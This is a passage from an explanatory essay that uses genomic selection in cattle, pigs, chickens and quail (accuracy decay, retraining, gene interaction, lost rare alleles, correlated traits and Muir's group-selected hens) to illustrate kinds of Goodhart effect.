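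Müller and colleagues also measured the more durable part of the accuracy separately. They fitted the equation in one population and applied it in another, founded by different parents from the same ancestral stock. The two populations shared the old associations between neighbouring positions but no recent family relationships. Accuracy was low from the start, but it declined little, and hardly at all when they chose the parents at random. When they based the predictions on pedigrees alone, accuracy started at 0.5 to 0.6 but reached zero within a few cycles of selection.

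The equation stayed accurate for longer when it was fitted on more data. Using 1,000 plants instead of 250 raised its accuracy and reduced the drop after the first cycle. Increasing the number of markers from about 250 to about 5,000 also helped. With few plants or few markers, the equation mainly reflects which families are good, but with more of both it can reflect which pieces of chromosome are good, and that information stays useful for longer.

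### Selecting on predicted values, on true values and at random

Müller and colleagues compared three ways to choose the parents. They selected on the equation's predictions, on true breeding values (which are known exactly in a simulation), or at random. They calculated the accuracy of the same unchanged equation in each case.

When parents were chosen at random, prediction accuracy declined slowly, from recombination and chance alone. It fell much faster, and to a similar extent, when parents were selected on either predicted or true values, even though the prediction equation had no influence on which plants became parents when selection was on true values.

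Much of the loss in accuracy therefore happens even when no one selects on the predictor. In the true-value arm, the breeder selects on the true value and never uses the predictor, but its accuracy still falls. This is not a Goodhart effect by the definition used here, because nobody optimized the predictor. A breeder who tracked only accuracy would struggle to tell this loss from a Goodhart effect, because the curves look alike.

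Targeting the predictor may still do extra harm, because the similar declines in accuracy in the two arms could result from different mixtures of causes. True and predicted values are correlated, so a plant with a high true value usually has a high score as well. If the correlation is 0.75, selecting on true values raises the average score by three quarters as much as selecting on the score would. The true-value arm therefore puts considerable indirect pressure on the score in the first cycle, when most accuracy is lost. It also puts more pressure on the causal loci than the predicted-value arm does.

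Inbreeding complicates the comparison further. With pedigree predictions, selecting on predicted values favoured close relatives and raised inbreeding, because members of a family have similar predictions. Selecting on true values caused less inbreeding, since two plants can be equally good without being related. If marker predictions behave similarly, as Müller and colleagues expect to some extent, inbreeding would have added to the decay in accuracy in the predicted-value arm. Yet accuracy didn't decay much faster there, so something else probably sped up the decay in the true-value arm. Selecting on true values changes the causal loci faster. It also makes the candidates more alike, which lowers the correlation between predicted and true values even if the prediction errors stay the same size.

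A cleaner experiment would fit two equations on separate sets of plants, select on one, and only monitor the other. Recombination, lost relationships and selection on the trait would affect both about equally. If the equation used for selection lost more accuracy than the monitored one, the difference would measure the loss caused by targeting it. The three arms can't be used to measure this difference, but they show that accuracy can fall rapidly without any targeting.

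### Declines in commercial pigs

Real herds show the same pattern over fewer generations. Hollifield and colleagues used records from Smithfield Premium Genetics, an American pig breeding company, on animals born between 2008 and 2020. The data included about 160,000 records of a growth trait and 27,669 of a fitness trait related to the number of offspring. They predicted later generations from the earlier ones' data, leaving out the later measurements, and estimated how accurate the predictions were for each later generation.

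In *Efficiency of Recurrent Genomic Selection in Panmictic Populations*, Viana, da Silva and Lopes (2025) report that prediction accuracy averaged 0.69 for growth and 0.46 for fitness in the first generation after the fitted data. By generation nine, the last they tested, it had dropped by an average of 0.13 for growth and 0.19 for fitness. They describe these drops as declines of 19 and 41 percent over nine generations. However, the averages combine data sets that ended between generations four and seven, and each decline is measured from the following generation, so it covers only one to four generations.

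The longest run used data from generations one to four to predict generations five to nine. Accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.42 for growth and from 0.46 to 0.22 for fitness. The predictions also became more inflated. The slope of the later evaluations on the early predictions fell from 0.84 to 0.66 for growth and from 0.63 to 0.21 for fitness, so by generation nine a predicted fitness lead of 100 units corresponded to a lead of about 21 in the later evaluations.

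The predictor for growth lost less accuracy than the predictor for fitness, even though the company had selected directly for growth in every generation and only indirectly for fitness. This suggests that direct selection for a trait is not the main reason its predictor loses accuracy. But growth also had a heritability of 0.21, compared with 0.06 for fitness, and about six times as many records. Hollifield and colleagues think the amount of information explains the difference. They estimate that a pig population has around 5,000 independent chromosome segments, and that the growth data were equivalent to 5,000 sires with 32 measured offspring each, which is enough to estimate the segments well. The fitness data were equivalent to about five offspring per sire.

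The declines may be somewhat overstated. The company had already selected the parents of the later generations of pigs, which tends to lower measured accuracy, and the method may correct for this only partly. The accuracies are also estimates, because no one can observe a real pig's true breeding value.

### Retraining and causal variants

Breeders deal with the decline mostly by *retraining*, which means updating the marker effects with measurements on newer animals. These animals are close relatives of the next candidates, and using their data replaces old associations with current ones. An AI developer can similarly refit a probe on a changed model.

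*A study of Genomic Prediction across Generations of Two Korean Pig Populations* (Cuyabano, Wackel and colleagues, 2019) compared fixed and updated reference populations in 3,149 Landrace and 5,053 Yorkshire pigs. Prediction accuracy declined for all five traits in both breeds when the first generation was kept as the permanent reference, but rose when the reference was updated. For the final group of Landrace pigs, the previous generation alone predicted four of the five traits about as well as all earlier generations together, though it had far fewer animals.

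Old records often add little accuracy once newer ones exist. In the commercial pigs, two or three generations of data predicted about as well as the complete history. *Response and inbreeding from a genomic selection experiment in layer chickens* found that records from relatives more than four generations away did not improve accuracy in laying hens. Recent data also predicts better when there is no selection. In *Effect of Genetic Architecture and Partitioning of Training Population on GEBVs*, Dutta, Wilmot and colleagues (2026) simulated ten generations of random mating and fitted predictions on three blocks of 3,000 animals. Predictions were more accurate when the block was closer to the generation being predicted.

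The loss from not retraining depends on the population. Viana and colleagues simulated seven cycles of selection for feed efficiency in broiler chickens. In their standard programme, the breeder measured 20 percent of each generation and updated the equation each time. Keeping the original equation reduced the total gain by 8.9 percent in a population with strong linkage disequilibrium and by 55 percent in one with weak linkage disequilibrium. In the first population, halving the number of new measurements reduced the gain by only 1.6 percent. A modest amount of new data seems to provide most of the benefit of retraining, although the simulation had only ten replicates.

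Retraining requires measuring the trait, which for some traits is slow, expensive or possible only after slaughter. Putting the causal variants themselves into the equation would be a more lasting remedy. Recombination cannot separate a variant from itself, so $c$ is zero and the association does not decay.

Yang and colleagues tested this in simulated livestock, where they knew every causal variant. Markers alone gave an accuracy of 0.76 in the generation after the fitted data. Adding the causal variants to the same pool as the markers raised accuracy by less than 0.01, because the model still treated them like the tens of thousands of uninformative positions. Accuracy reached 0.83 when the causal variants had a separate term in the model, and it was highest when they included only the variants that explained 80 percent of the genetic variance. Including all of them lowered accuracy to 0.80,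 because the model gave thousands of variants with tiny effects the same weight as those with larger effects. Weighting each variant by its true contribution fixed this, but breeders don't know the true contributions in real populations.

A breeder can get part of the benefit by using a method that concentrates on a few promising positions. *Mixture models detect large effect QTL better than GBLUP* (a QTL is a stretch of DNA that affects a measurable trait) reports a test in laying hens on a trait influenced by one locus of large effect. The researchers fitted several equations on only 295 birds and applied them to the next seven generations. Predictions from pedigree had no real power after the first generation. In the seventh, equations that spread the effect over all markers explained 4 percent of the variation in the trait, while those that assumed most markers have no effect explained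 10 percent. This advantage should be smaller for a trait like milk yield, which depends on very many variants of small effect.

### Editing a marker

These declines can all happen without anyone tampering with the markers. But suppose a breeder could edit a marker that has an estimated effect of three kilograms of milk per copy. The marker does not affect milk itself, but is always inherited with a causal variant that does. If the breeder changed both copies of the marker in a calf embryo from the unfavourable to the favourable version, the calf's score would rise by six kilograms, but its true breeding value and milk yield would not change.

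Suppose the breeder instead selects a calf that inherited two favourable copies. Its score is higher by the same six kilograms, but it also inherited the causal variant, because the marker and the variant sit on the same piece of chromosome. Its descendants will tend to inherit the two together until recombination separates them. Selection keeps intact the process that ties the marker to milk yield, which editing bypasses. Manheim and Garrabrant draw this distinction between selection and intervention, and only the edit is a causal Goodhart effect in their sense.

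Editing the causal variant would work. Viana and colleagues mention an earlier simulation of chicken breeding in which genetic gain increased with the number of genes the breeders edited. The marker itself has no effect on milk, but a breeder who selects on it can ignore that as long as the association holds.

Once the edited calf has descendants, the edit also makes the equation less accurate for other animals. Suppose that a quarter of all chromosomes with the favourable marker version got it through editing and lack the causal variant. A copy of the marker is then worth 2.25 kilograms on average instead of three. Recombination also separates the marker from the causal variant, but rarely, and it produces chromosomes with only the causal variant as often as chromosomes with only the marker. While the breeder uses the old equation, selection on this marker doesn't remove chromosomes that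 have only the marker, because they score as well as intact ones. If the breeder retrains the equation using this marker alone, the edited calf's advantage in score falls from six kilograms to four and a half, but its true advantage is zero because the edit didn't add the causal variant.

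## Allele-frequency shifts and marker effects that change

A prediction equation built on the causal variants themselves avoids linkage decay but can still become less accurate over time. The value of passing on an *allele* (one version of a gene) depends on which other alleles are common in the population, and selection changes which ones are common.

### The average effect of a gene

Suppose a gene has two alleles, a favoured one with frequency $p$ and another with frequency $q = 1-p$. Animals with two copies of the favoured allele perform $a$ units above the midpoint between the two pure types, animals with no copies perform $a$ units below it, and animals with one copy perform $d$ units above it. When $d$ is zero, one copy has half the effect of two. Geneticists call any other case *dominance*.

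A parent passes on one allele, and a random mate supplies the second. Calves that receive the favoured allele from the parent average $pa + qd$, and calves that receive the other allele average $pd - qa$. The difference is the *average effect of a gene substitution*:

$$\alpha = a + d(q - p)$$

A true breeding value is a sum of these average effects, which the marker equation tries to estimate. With $a = 1$, they depend on dominance and frequency as follows:

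| Dominance | Favoured allele at 20% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d = 0$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $d = 1$ | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| $d = 1.5$ | 1.9 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

In the bottom row, animals with one copy perform best. While the favoured allele is rare, an extra copy is usually an animal's first and improves it greatly. Once the allele is common, an extra copy is usually an animal's second and makes it slightly worse. The effect changes sign when the allele's frequency reaches five sixths, or about 83 percent. With $d = 1$ the effect shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative, and with $d = 0$ it does not change.

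Suppose a breeder estimates the effect as 1.9 when the allele is at 20 percent, and selects on that estimate until every animal has two copies. The equation predicts that the herd's average will rise by 3.04 units. It actually rises by 1.20 until the allele reaches 83 percent, then falls by 0.08, for a net gain of 1.12 units, a little over a third of the prediction. Most of the shortfall comes from the shrinking effect, and very little from the change of sign.

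This closely matches the straight-line case of Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal effect. In the original data, the 4 percent of animals with two copies already perform worse than those with one, but an equation with a single effect per marker cannot represent that.

### Interaction between genes

A gene's effect can also change when its own frequency stays the same. Geneticists call interaction between genes *epistasis*. Legarra, Garcia-Baccino and colleagues (2021), in *The correlation of substitution effects across populations and generations*, give the formula for two genes that are inherited independently:

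$$\alpha_1 = a_1 + (q_1 - p_1)d_1 + (p_2 - q_2)\,aa_{12}$$

The subscripts number the genes, and $aa_{12}$ measures how strongly they interact. If $a_1$ is 1, $d_1$ is zero and $aa_{12}$ is 2, then raising the second gene's favoured allele from 20 to 90 percent changes the first gene's effect from −0.2 to 2.6, so an allele that a breeder was right to select against becomes very valuable.

Real genes have different effects in different populations. Legarra and colleagues cite the gene DGAT1. One of its alleles lowers milk yield by 611 kilograms in Montbéliarde cattle, 351 in Holsteins and 142 in Normandes, while the genetic standard deviation for the trait is about 600 kilograms. Legarra and colleagues think dominance or interaction is a plausible cause, though differences in environment may explain part of the gap.

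Legarra and colleagues also worked out how fast effects should change within a breed when gene frequencies move only by chance. They expect a correlation between effects ten generations apart of 0.78 to 0.87 for milk yield in cattle and 0.93 to 0.96 for litter size in pigs. The cattle figures rest on an unusually high published estimate of interaction. Even so, they conclude that breeders would need to keep re-estimating effects in the long run if the causal genes were known.

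### Fifty generations of simulated selection

Selection changes allele frequencies much faster than chance does. In *The long-term effects of genomic selection* (2022), Wientjes, Bijma and colleagues simulated 50 generations of a livestock population. Each generation had 1,000 animals, of which the best 100 males and 100 females became parents. The trait depended on 2,000 causal loci at the start, and new mutations added others. The breeders re-estimated breeding values every generation, using 20,000 markers and records from the previous three generations.

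The researchers compared genomic selection with pedigree selection, random choice of parents, and *mass selection*, in which breeders choose animals on their own measured performance. They ran each method on three versions of the trait: one in which gene effects simply added up, one with dominance, and one with both dominance and interactions between genes. They copied the interactions from a network observed in yeast, in which 90 percent of the genes interact with at least one other. They repeated every combination 20 times.

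Dominance alone changed the average effects little. Among loci that still varied, the effects in generation 50 had a correlation of 0.94 with those in generation 0. Few genes in the simulation had a $d$ larger than $a$, so few effects could change sign as in the worked example. With interactions, the correlation fell to 0.45 under genomic selection that used the candidates' own records, and some effects changed sign.

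The true gene effects had a correlation above 0.99 from one generation to the next, but breeding values went out of date much sooner than one would expect from that figure. Wientjes and colleagues calculated the breeding values of the animals in generation 50 twice, with the true effects of that generation and with those of generation 47. The correlation between the two sets was only 0.87, so a breeder who knew every gene effect perfectly would still have lost a noticeable amount of accuracy in three generations. The researchers think this is because effects probably changed fastest at the loci that matter most to breeding values, those with large effects or with two common alleles.

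Marker effects can change without an opponent exploiting the marker equation. In the simulation, for the trait with interactions, the effects in generations 0 and 50 had a correlation of 0.95 when parents were chosen at random, 0.65 under mass selection, which uses no marker equation, and 0.51 under pedigree selection. The effects changed most under the methods that shifted allele frequencies furthest, whether or not those methods used markers.

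The changes overlap somewhat with the causal kind of Goodhart effect. A breeder who chooses parents once is only selecting among existing animals. Over many rounds, the breeder changes the population, which changes each gene's average effect and therefore the link between score and goal. But the genes still cause the trait, unlike the edited marker in the earlier example. If someone replaced the other allele with the favoured one in random animals while the favoured allele was at 20 percent, performance would rise by 1.9 units per copy on average. The failure is mainly extremal because the mistake is expecting the same gain at 90 percent.

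### Does interaction slow genetic gain?

In the Wageningen simulations, interactions reduced the gain from genomic selection. With purely additive effects, genomic selection that used the candidates' own records raised performance by 29.4 genetic standard deviations over 50 generations, compared with 27.3 for mass selection. With interactions, it raised performance by 20.2, slightly less than the 20.9 for mass selection. These gains are compared per generation, but genomic selection often allows shorter generations. The trait with interactions also had a lower heritability, about 0.25 instead of 0.40, which would have slowed progress even if no effect had changed.

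In their 2025 simulations of feed efficiency in broiler chickens, Viana and colleagues tested seven types of gene interaction and a mixture of them, with half of the genes interacting. In all but one case, genomic selection gained between 4.1 and 46.2 percent less over seven cycles than it did without interaction, even though the breeders updated the equation with records from a tenth of each generation. With *dominant epistasis*, in which one allele of the first gene masks the second gene, the gain was 16.4 percent higher, which the researchers could not fully explain.

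The interactions accounted for only about 1 to 3.5 percent of the genetic variance, so the losses look surprisingly large. The starting populations may partly explain them. Several types of interaction reduced the genetic variance by up to 69 percent before selection began, which left the breeder less variation to select on. The reduced gains therefore cannot all count as evidence that changing effects made the equation's predictions less accurate.

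Interaction between genes can also increase the response to selection. Forneris, Vitezica and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of epistasis on response to genomic selection using complete sequence data*, simulated seven generations of selection starting from real fruit-fly genomes. When they selected for higher values of the trait, it rose by about ten standard deviations with interaction and eight without. When they selected for lower values, interaction cut the response from about two standard deviations to one. Favourable alleles strengthened each other's effects under upward selection and weakened them under downward selection.

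Viana, DoVale and Fritsche-Neto (2026), in *Optimizing progeny size and number of crosses under genomic selection*, simulated a rice programme whose equation included a term for interaction. After ten cycles with 200 offspring per cross, average performance had risen by 58 percent without interaction, 80 percent with a moderate amount and 100 percent with a high amount. Each scenario started from a different population, so these percentages are only roughly comparable. Rice breeders also develop inbred lines, which pass on favourable combinations of genes intact, whereas reproduction in cattle and chickens breaks up these combinations in every generation.

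### The Bulmer effect

Selection reduces the genetic differences among candidates even before allele frequencies change much. An animal with a poor allele at one gene can become a parent only if good alleles at other genes make up for it. Favourable alleles at different genes therefore occur together less often among the chosen parents than they would by chance. The resulting loss of genetic variance is called the *Bulmer effect*, after the geneticist Michael Bulmer.

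*Emerging issues in genomic selection* illustrates it with two genes in an organism that has only one copy of each chromosome. Four types are equally common at first. The type with both favourable alleles has a trait value of 2, the two types with one have a value of 1, and the type with none has a value of 0. If selection multiplies the share of the best type by $1+s$ and that of the worst by $1-s$, the linkage disequilibrium between the favourable alleles becomes

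$$D = -\frac{s^2}{16}$$

With $s$ at 0.4, the best type, which carries both favourable alleles, rises to 35 percent of the population. Each favourable allele now has a frequency of 60 percent, so the two would occur together in 36 percent of the population if they were independent. The shortfall reflects a negative association between them. The variance of the trait falls from 0.50 to 0.46, half because of the new allele frequencies and half because of the negative association.

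The strength of selection determines how much the parents' scores vary. According to *Response to genomic selection*, choosing the candidates above a cut-off reduces the variance of the score among them by the fraction

$$k = i(i - x)$$

where $i$ is the selection intensity and $x$ the cut-off in standard deviations. For a breeder who keeps the best fifth, $k$ is 0.78. If the accuracy $r$ is 0.7, the variance of the parents' true breeding values falls by $kr^2$, or 38 percent. Half of the variation among offspring normally comes from which of its two alleles each parent happens to pass on, and selection of parents leaves that half alone at first. The variance among offspring therefore falls by about 19 percent. Schrauf, Vandenplas and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic selection strategies and their potential to maintain rare alleles*, who reused the Wageningen set-up, report a drop of roughly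 20 percent after one generation. Real populations show the effect too. In a French breed of dairy sheep with 1.8 million milk records, the genetic variance among females fell by about 13 percent.

The Bulmer effect also lowers accuracy, even if every marker effect in the equation remains correct, because selection reduces the variation that the score captures but not the variation that it misses. In the example above, accuracy would fall from 0.70 to about 0.61 in the next generation, assuming that the equation predicts differences within families as well as it predicts differences between them. A second equation of equal quality, with independent errors and no role in choosing the parents, would fall only to about 0.66. Selecting on a predictor can therefore reduce its accuracy more than selecting on the trait itself would. But the slope of true values on predictions stays at one, meaning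 that the equation still gives the right expected values, so this is a regressional effect.

Recombination gradually undoes these negative associations, so much of the hidden variance would return if selection stopped. It is less clear how much of the long-run loss is temporary. In the simulations in *Effect of manipulating recombination rates on response to selection*, after 32 generations the genetic variance was 47 percent of the variance expected from gene frequencies alone, and after 72 generations it was 31 percent. Wientjes and colleagues found a fairly small difference between actual and expected variance in their simulations, and attribute most of the loss to permanent changes in gene frequencies.

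### Fixation and lost alleles

An allele is *fixed* when every animal has two copies of it. Only a new mutation or an outside animal can then bring back the other allele. After 50 generations of genomic selection in the Wageningen simulations, less than 20 percent of the original genetic variance remained when gene effects were additive, compared with about 40 percent under mass selection. Wientjes and colleagues note that real populations generally lose less. Their simulated genome was only about a third of the normal size, and each locus may have had a larger effect than real loci do.

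In a second paper with the same main title, Wientjes, Bijma and colleagues (2023) tracked individual loci. Under genomic selection with own records and additive effects, 46 percent of the loci that varied at the start became fixed for the favourable allele and 21 percent for the unfavourable one. In a simulated population with the same effective size but no selection, chance alone fixed the unfavourable allele at about 15.5 percent of loci. Genomic selection therefore raised the share of loci fixed for the unfavourable allele by nearly 6 percentage points. The corresponding increase under mass selection was 2 points.

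The researchers attribute this to *hitchhiking*. When an allele with a large benefit spreads quickly, nearby alleles on the chromosome spread with it, whether good or bad, because recombination is too slow to separate them. The researchers calculated an apparent effect for each locus, which included the influence of linked genes, and found that its correlation with the locus's own effect was below 0.2. The change in an allele's frequency from one generation to the next had almost no correlation with the allele's own effect.

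Hitchhiking overlaps most clearly with causal Goodhart effects. A breeder who took an allele's rapid spread as evidence that it improves the trait would often be wrong, and inserting that allele into other animals could achieve nothing or do harm. Wientjes and colleagues expect smaller losses in commercial herds because breeders select for many traits at once, which spreads selection pressure over more genes.

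Rare favourable alleles are especially easy to lose. Few animals carry them, so the data contain little information about their effects, and ridge regression pulls the estimates towards zero. They also contribute little to the current variance. An allele at 1 percent frequency contributes about a twenty-fifth as much as one at 50 percent with the same average effect. A score that ranks today's candidates well can therefore give little or no weight to an allele that would greatly improve the population if it became common.

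Jannink showed how damaging this can be in a simulation of barley. He used marker data from 192 breeding lines and randomly chose 100 markers to serve as causal genes with additive effects. Over 20 seasons, genomic selection completed 19 cycles and selection on measured performance completed ten. Genomic selection gained faster at first but reached a plateau after about 12 cycles, whether the initial data covered 200 plants or 1,000. Selection on measured performance was still making progress at the end. The genomic programme had lost many favourable alleles and much of its genetic variance. Markers near the causal genes had also become fixed, leaving more distant markers to track the genes that still varied.

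The gene effects in this simulation never changed, so dominance and interaction cannot explain the plateau. Losing a rare allele is hardly a failure of the score if the breeder cares only about the next generation, but it is one if the goal is improvement over many generations, which an ordinary genomic breeding value does not measure.

Jannink therefore tested a score that gave extra weight to rare favourable marker alleles. It increased final gain by 14 to 28 percent, depending on the settings, and hardly reduced early gain. Rare alleles became more common, which at first increased genetic variance, and fewer favourable alleles disappeared. He recognized that his design suited the method, because he had given rare alleles larger effects. When he drew the effects without regard to frequency, the benefit was still 10 to 15 percent.

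Schrauf and colleagues tested a more recent version of the weights in the Wageningen population:

$$w_j = a_t\,(2p_j)^{a_t - 1}$$

Here $p_j$ is the frequency of the allele that appears favourable at marker $j$, and $a_t$ is a setting that rises from 0.2 to 1 over the planning period. At the start, an allele at 1 percent gets about 23 times the weight of an allele at 50 percent. By the end, all weights equal one, so the breeder selects on the ordinary score.

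Ordinary genomic selection was ahead for the first 20 to 24 generations, or 50 to 60 years at two and a half years per generation. Weighted genomic selection then overtook it in all three versions of the trait. The researchers also tried to protect rare alleles directly by limiting how far the favourable ones could decline in each generation, but the limit they chose made no difference. Wientjes and colleagues consider it unrealistic for breeding programmes to optimize long-term gain, because that means giving up short-term gain while competing with other breeding companies.

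## Neglected traits, competing hens and other forces against the breeder's goal

Lucky errors, recombination and shifting gene frequencies all make a marker score less accurate, but none of them opposes the breeder. Breeding also involves traits that trade off against each other, animals that compete, natural selection, and owners who profit from high scores. Some of these come much closer than others to an opponent that adapts against the predictor.

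A proxy may fail even if no one opposes the goal. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that pressure towards failure arises under two conditions. Something must reward or select "agents" on the proxy, and there must be many ways to raise the proxy that are partly independent of the goal. When colonial officials in Hanoi paid for rat tails in 1902, for example, some residents bred rats.

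Agents in this sense don't have to be conscious or even active. If candidates vary at random and selection favours high scores, easy ways to score well will eventually emerge. Breeding meets both conditions, so on this account Goodhart's law can apply to it without an adversary. However, John and colleagues say their claim that more complex systems make failure more likely still needs rigorous testing. They also stress that other forces can limit the pressure.

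### Correlated responses in neglected traits

When breeders select for one trait, other traits change too, because many genes affect more than one trait. The *genetic correlation* $r_g$ is the correlation between animals' true breeding values for two traits. If breeders select only for trait X, the expected change in trait Y per generation, called the *correlated response*, is

$$CR_Y = i \, r \, r_g \, \sigma_{A,Y}$$

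This is the breeder's equation for one generation. It uses the intensity $i$ and accuracy $r$ of selection on X, the genetic standard deviation of Y, and $r_g$, which converts a gain in X into a change in Y.

Suppose milk yield and fertility have a genetic correlation of −0.3. In the invented example from the background section, milk improved by 0.23 genetic standard deviations a year when breeders waited for daughters and by 0.49 when they used DNA testing. Fertility would then fall by about 0.07 a year with the old method and 0.15 with the new one. The loss per unit of milk gained is the same, but it happens about twice as fast.

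The faster decline matters because farmers partly make up for it with better feed, housing and veterinary care, and these don't improve any faster when genomic selection speeds up genetic change. If better management raises fertility by 0.10 a year, farmers would see a slight improvement under the old method and a decline under the new one. *Potential negative effects of genomic selection* (Misztal and Lourenco, 2024) makes this argument about "fitness traits" such as fertility and survival.

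Dairy cattle show such a trade-off between heat tolerance and production. *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection*, a 2023 slide presentation by the same two researchers, puts the genetic correlation between the two traits at about −0.4. Farmers installed better sprinklers and fans. When fertility stayed poor, they inseminated cows on a fixed schedule, and when too few cows survived, they used sexed semen to get more female calves. Selection for fertility and survival also partly protected heat tolerance, although it was not itself a target.

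Misztal and Lourenco add that the trade-off can get worse. An animal that puts more energy into production has less left for everything else. *Estimation of heritabilities and genetic correlations by time slices using predictivity* (2025) cites measurements from a commercial pig population under genomic selection. Within a few years, the heritability of a growth trait (the share of its variation due to inherited differences) halved, and its correlation with a fitness trait became 50 percent more antagonistic. The change in the correlation was smaller when the researchers included DNA data.

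Neglecting a trait becomes a Goodhart effect when its correlation with the selected trait changes. If a breeder values one standard deviation of fertility as much as one of growth, and the correlation between them is −0.2, a gain of one standard deviation in growth is worth 0.8 in total because fertility falls by 0.2. If the correlation moves to −0.3, the same gain is worth 0.7. A breeder who still uses the old correlation will weight the traits wrongly and make less progress than planned.

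The evidence that neglected traits are deteriorating is weak. Misztal and Lourenco rely on what they call "unofficial reports" from the industry. In their slides, they list falling sow survival, worse feet and legs in beef cattle, short teats and more calf deaths in dairy herds, and declining disease resistance across species. They give no rates and no comparison with herds bred in other ways. They also raise the possibility that recessive genes are responsible. A harmful recessive gene from a popular sire could kill calves even if there were no trade-off between calf survival and production, and breeders could deal with it by testing for the gene.

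*Genetic parameters via predictivity in large populations under strong genomic selection* (2026) simulated selection only for production and found that fitness declined. But its definition of fitness included more of the production trait in each generation, which partly built the worsening trade-off into the model.

Real dairy data partly contradict the warning. According to *Revolutionize livestock breeding in the future*, genomic selection made some traits with low heritability improve three to four times as fast as before in American dairy cows, a larger speedup than for yield. Van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021) recount in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* that breeding for milk had reduced fertility, but genomic information then helped fertility improve faster.

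These results fit Misztal and Lourenco's own expectation that genomic selection can improve fitness traits that have plenty of records. They expect more trouble in other species because fertility records are scarcer there. Breeders have about one fertility record per production record in cattle, one per 15 in pigs and one per 200 in laying hens. In their pig example, with 1,000 sows per generation and 15 piglets per sow, growth improves by 0.65 standard deviations per generation, while the number of piglets born dead improves by only 0.02.

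They propose finding the declining traits, recording them, adding them to the selection index and re-estimating correlations every generation. Where a trait is hard to record, they suggest selecting for survival or length of productive life. Early deaths are a particular problem, because an animal that dies before anyone tests its DNA adds nothing to the marker equation. Breeders may also react late. Groen Kennisnet's *Negative effects of animal breeding* (2024), a textbook chapter, notes that people usually recognize such effects only afterwards, because ruling out coincidence takes time. In the *Interpretive Summary* of their paper, Misztal and Lourenco warn that the damage may be hard to reverse.

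Correlated responses work against the breeder's goal because the score leaves out part of it. They don't involve directed variation, since a calf's genes still come from its parents by Mendel's rules, whatever the score. They also don't involve a competing reward, since nobody benefits from poor fertility.

### Muir's caged hens

Hens that share a cage affect each other's survival and egg production, and may peck out each other's feathers or kill each other. *The genetic architecture of socially-affected traits* reports mortality of 22 to 37 percent in crossbred hens with intact beaks, compared with 2 to 3 percent in beak-trimmed hens of the same crosses. A breeder who ranks hens by their own performance does not penalize a hen for harming her cage mates.

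The geneticist William Muir began selecting whole families of White Leghorns in 1982. He housed each sire's family together in a cage and kept or rejected the family as a whole (Muir 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*). He also maintained an unselected control line, with one bird per cage.

| Selected line, group cages | Early in the experiment | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
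| Annual mortality | 68% (generation 2) | 8.8% |
| Days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. By the sixth, mortality was about the same as the 9.1 percent among the control hens, which lived alone. Multiplying days survived by the rate of laying gives almost exactly the egg totals in the table. Days survived roughly doubled, while the rate of laying rose by less than a third, so most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer.

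The control hens lived alone, so we cannot tell from them how much an unselected line in group cages would have changed over the same years. Better conditions could therefore explain part of the fall in mortality. But *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) describes a comparison in the seventh generation in which all birds lived in group cages. The selected hens had better plumage than both the control line and a commercial line.

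Popular versions of the story are simpler. Purdue Alumnus, a university magazine, describes two cages of nine hens, one holding a productive group and the other the best individual layers. The evidence on individual selection comes from a separate line bred from the same base population. *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) reports that individual selection lowered egg production and raised mortality, with extensive feather pecking.

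Quantitative geneticists explain the reversal by giving each bird two breeding values. The *direct* value $A_D$ is the effect of a bird's genes on its own performance, and the *social* value $A_S$ is their effect on each cage-mate. In a cage of $n$ birds, the total effect of a bird's genes is

$$T = A_D + (n-1)A_S$$

Suppose a hen's genes add ten eggs to her own total but reduce the total of each of her eight cage-mates by two. Her total value is −6 eggs, but someone who counts only her own eggs would rate her as a good hen.

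If cage-mates are unrelated, selecting the best individuals improves the population only when

$$\sigma^2_{A_D} + (n-1)\,\sigma_{A_{DS}} > 0$$

where $\sigma^2_{A_D}$ is the variance of the direct values and $\sigma_{A_{DS}}$ is their covariance with the social values. With a variance of 1, a covariance of −0.2 and nine birds per cage, the sum is −0.6, so selecting for more eggs would reduce the average.

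Ellen and colleagues used estimates from real crossbred hens to predict the change in survival, in days per generation, at a selection intensity of one:

| Selection on | Unrelated cage-mates | Half-sisters | Full sisters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual survival | −8.1 | 0.0 | 8.1 |
| Group survival | 10.5 | 17.5 | 24.1 |

Relatedness among cage-mates helps because a hen that harms her sisters lowers the average survival of her own family, which shares many of her genes. The conflict doesn't arise in every population. In a purebred line where direct and social values covaried positively, selecting individuals with unrelated cage-mates would add 9.7 days to survival.

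If a breeding value predicts only the direct effect, its accuracy for the total effect is roughly its ordinary accuracy multiplied by the correlation between the direct and total values. When that correlation is negative, selecting on a more accurate breeding value makes the total value decline faster. A marker equation fitted to individual egg records from cages of unrelated hens would have the same problem.

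*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, a study of rabbits, describes an earlier quail experiment that supports this theory. Researchers selected two lines of quail for body weight over 23 cycles, while the birds had limited access to feed. Selecting on total values raised weight by 0.52 grams per hatch. Selecting on direct values alone did not increase weight, and deaths rose by 0.32 per hatch.

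In a later experiment, Muir and colleagues selected two groups of quail using the same kind of breeding value, but housed one group with relatives and the other with unrelated birds. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per cycle among birds housed with relatives and 0.13 grams among the others, while mortality was 6.6 and 8.5 percent, respectively. Only the housing differed, and keeping relatives together made the same statistical method take into account how a bird's family performed as a group.

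Results under commercial conditions have been less dramatic. Ellen and colleagues describe an experiment in which breeders selected individually housed hens based on how long their caged relatives survived. In the three generations that had both a high-survival and a low-survival line, the high-survival line lived 26 to 29 days longer. Compared with an unselected control, it lived 13 days longer in the first generation, 12 days less in the fifth and 19 days longer in the sixth. The breeders had to mate the birds before they had much survival data, and deaths from cannibalism depend heavily on lighting, crowding and climate.

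Muir's hens are a less clear example of a competing reward than the toxicity experiment described earlier, in which one part of the training objective favoured toxic text and another penalized it. Under individual selection, the egg count is the only reward, and it directly favours a hen that takes more than her share of the feed, which the breeder doesn't want.

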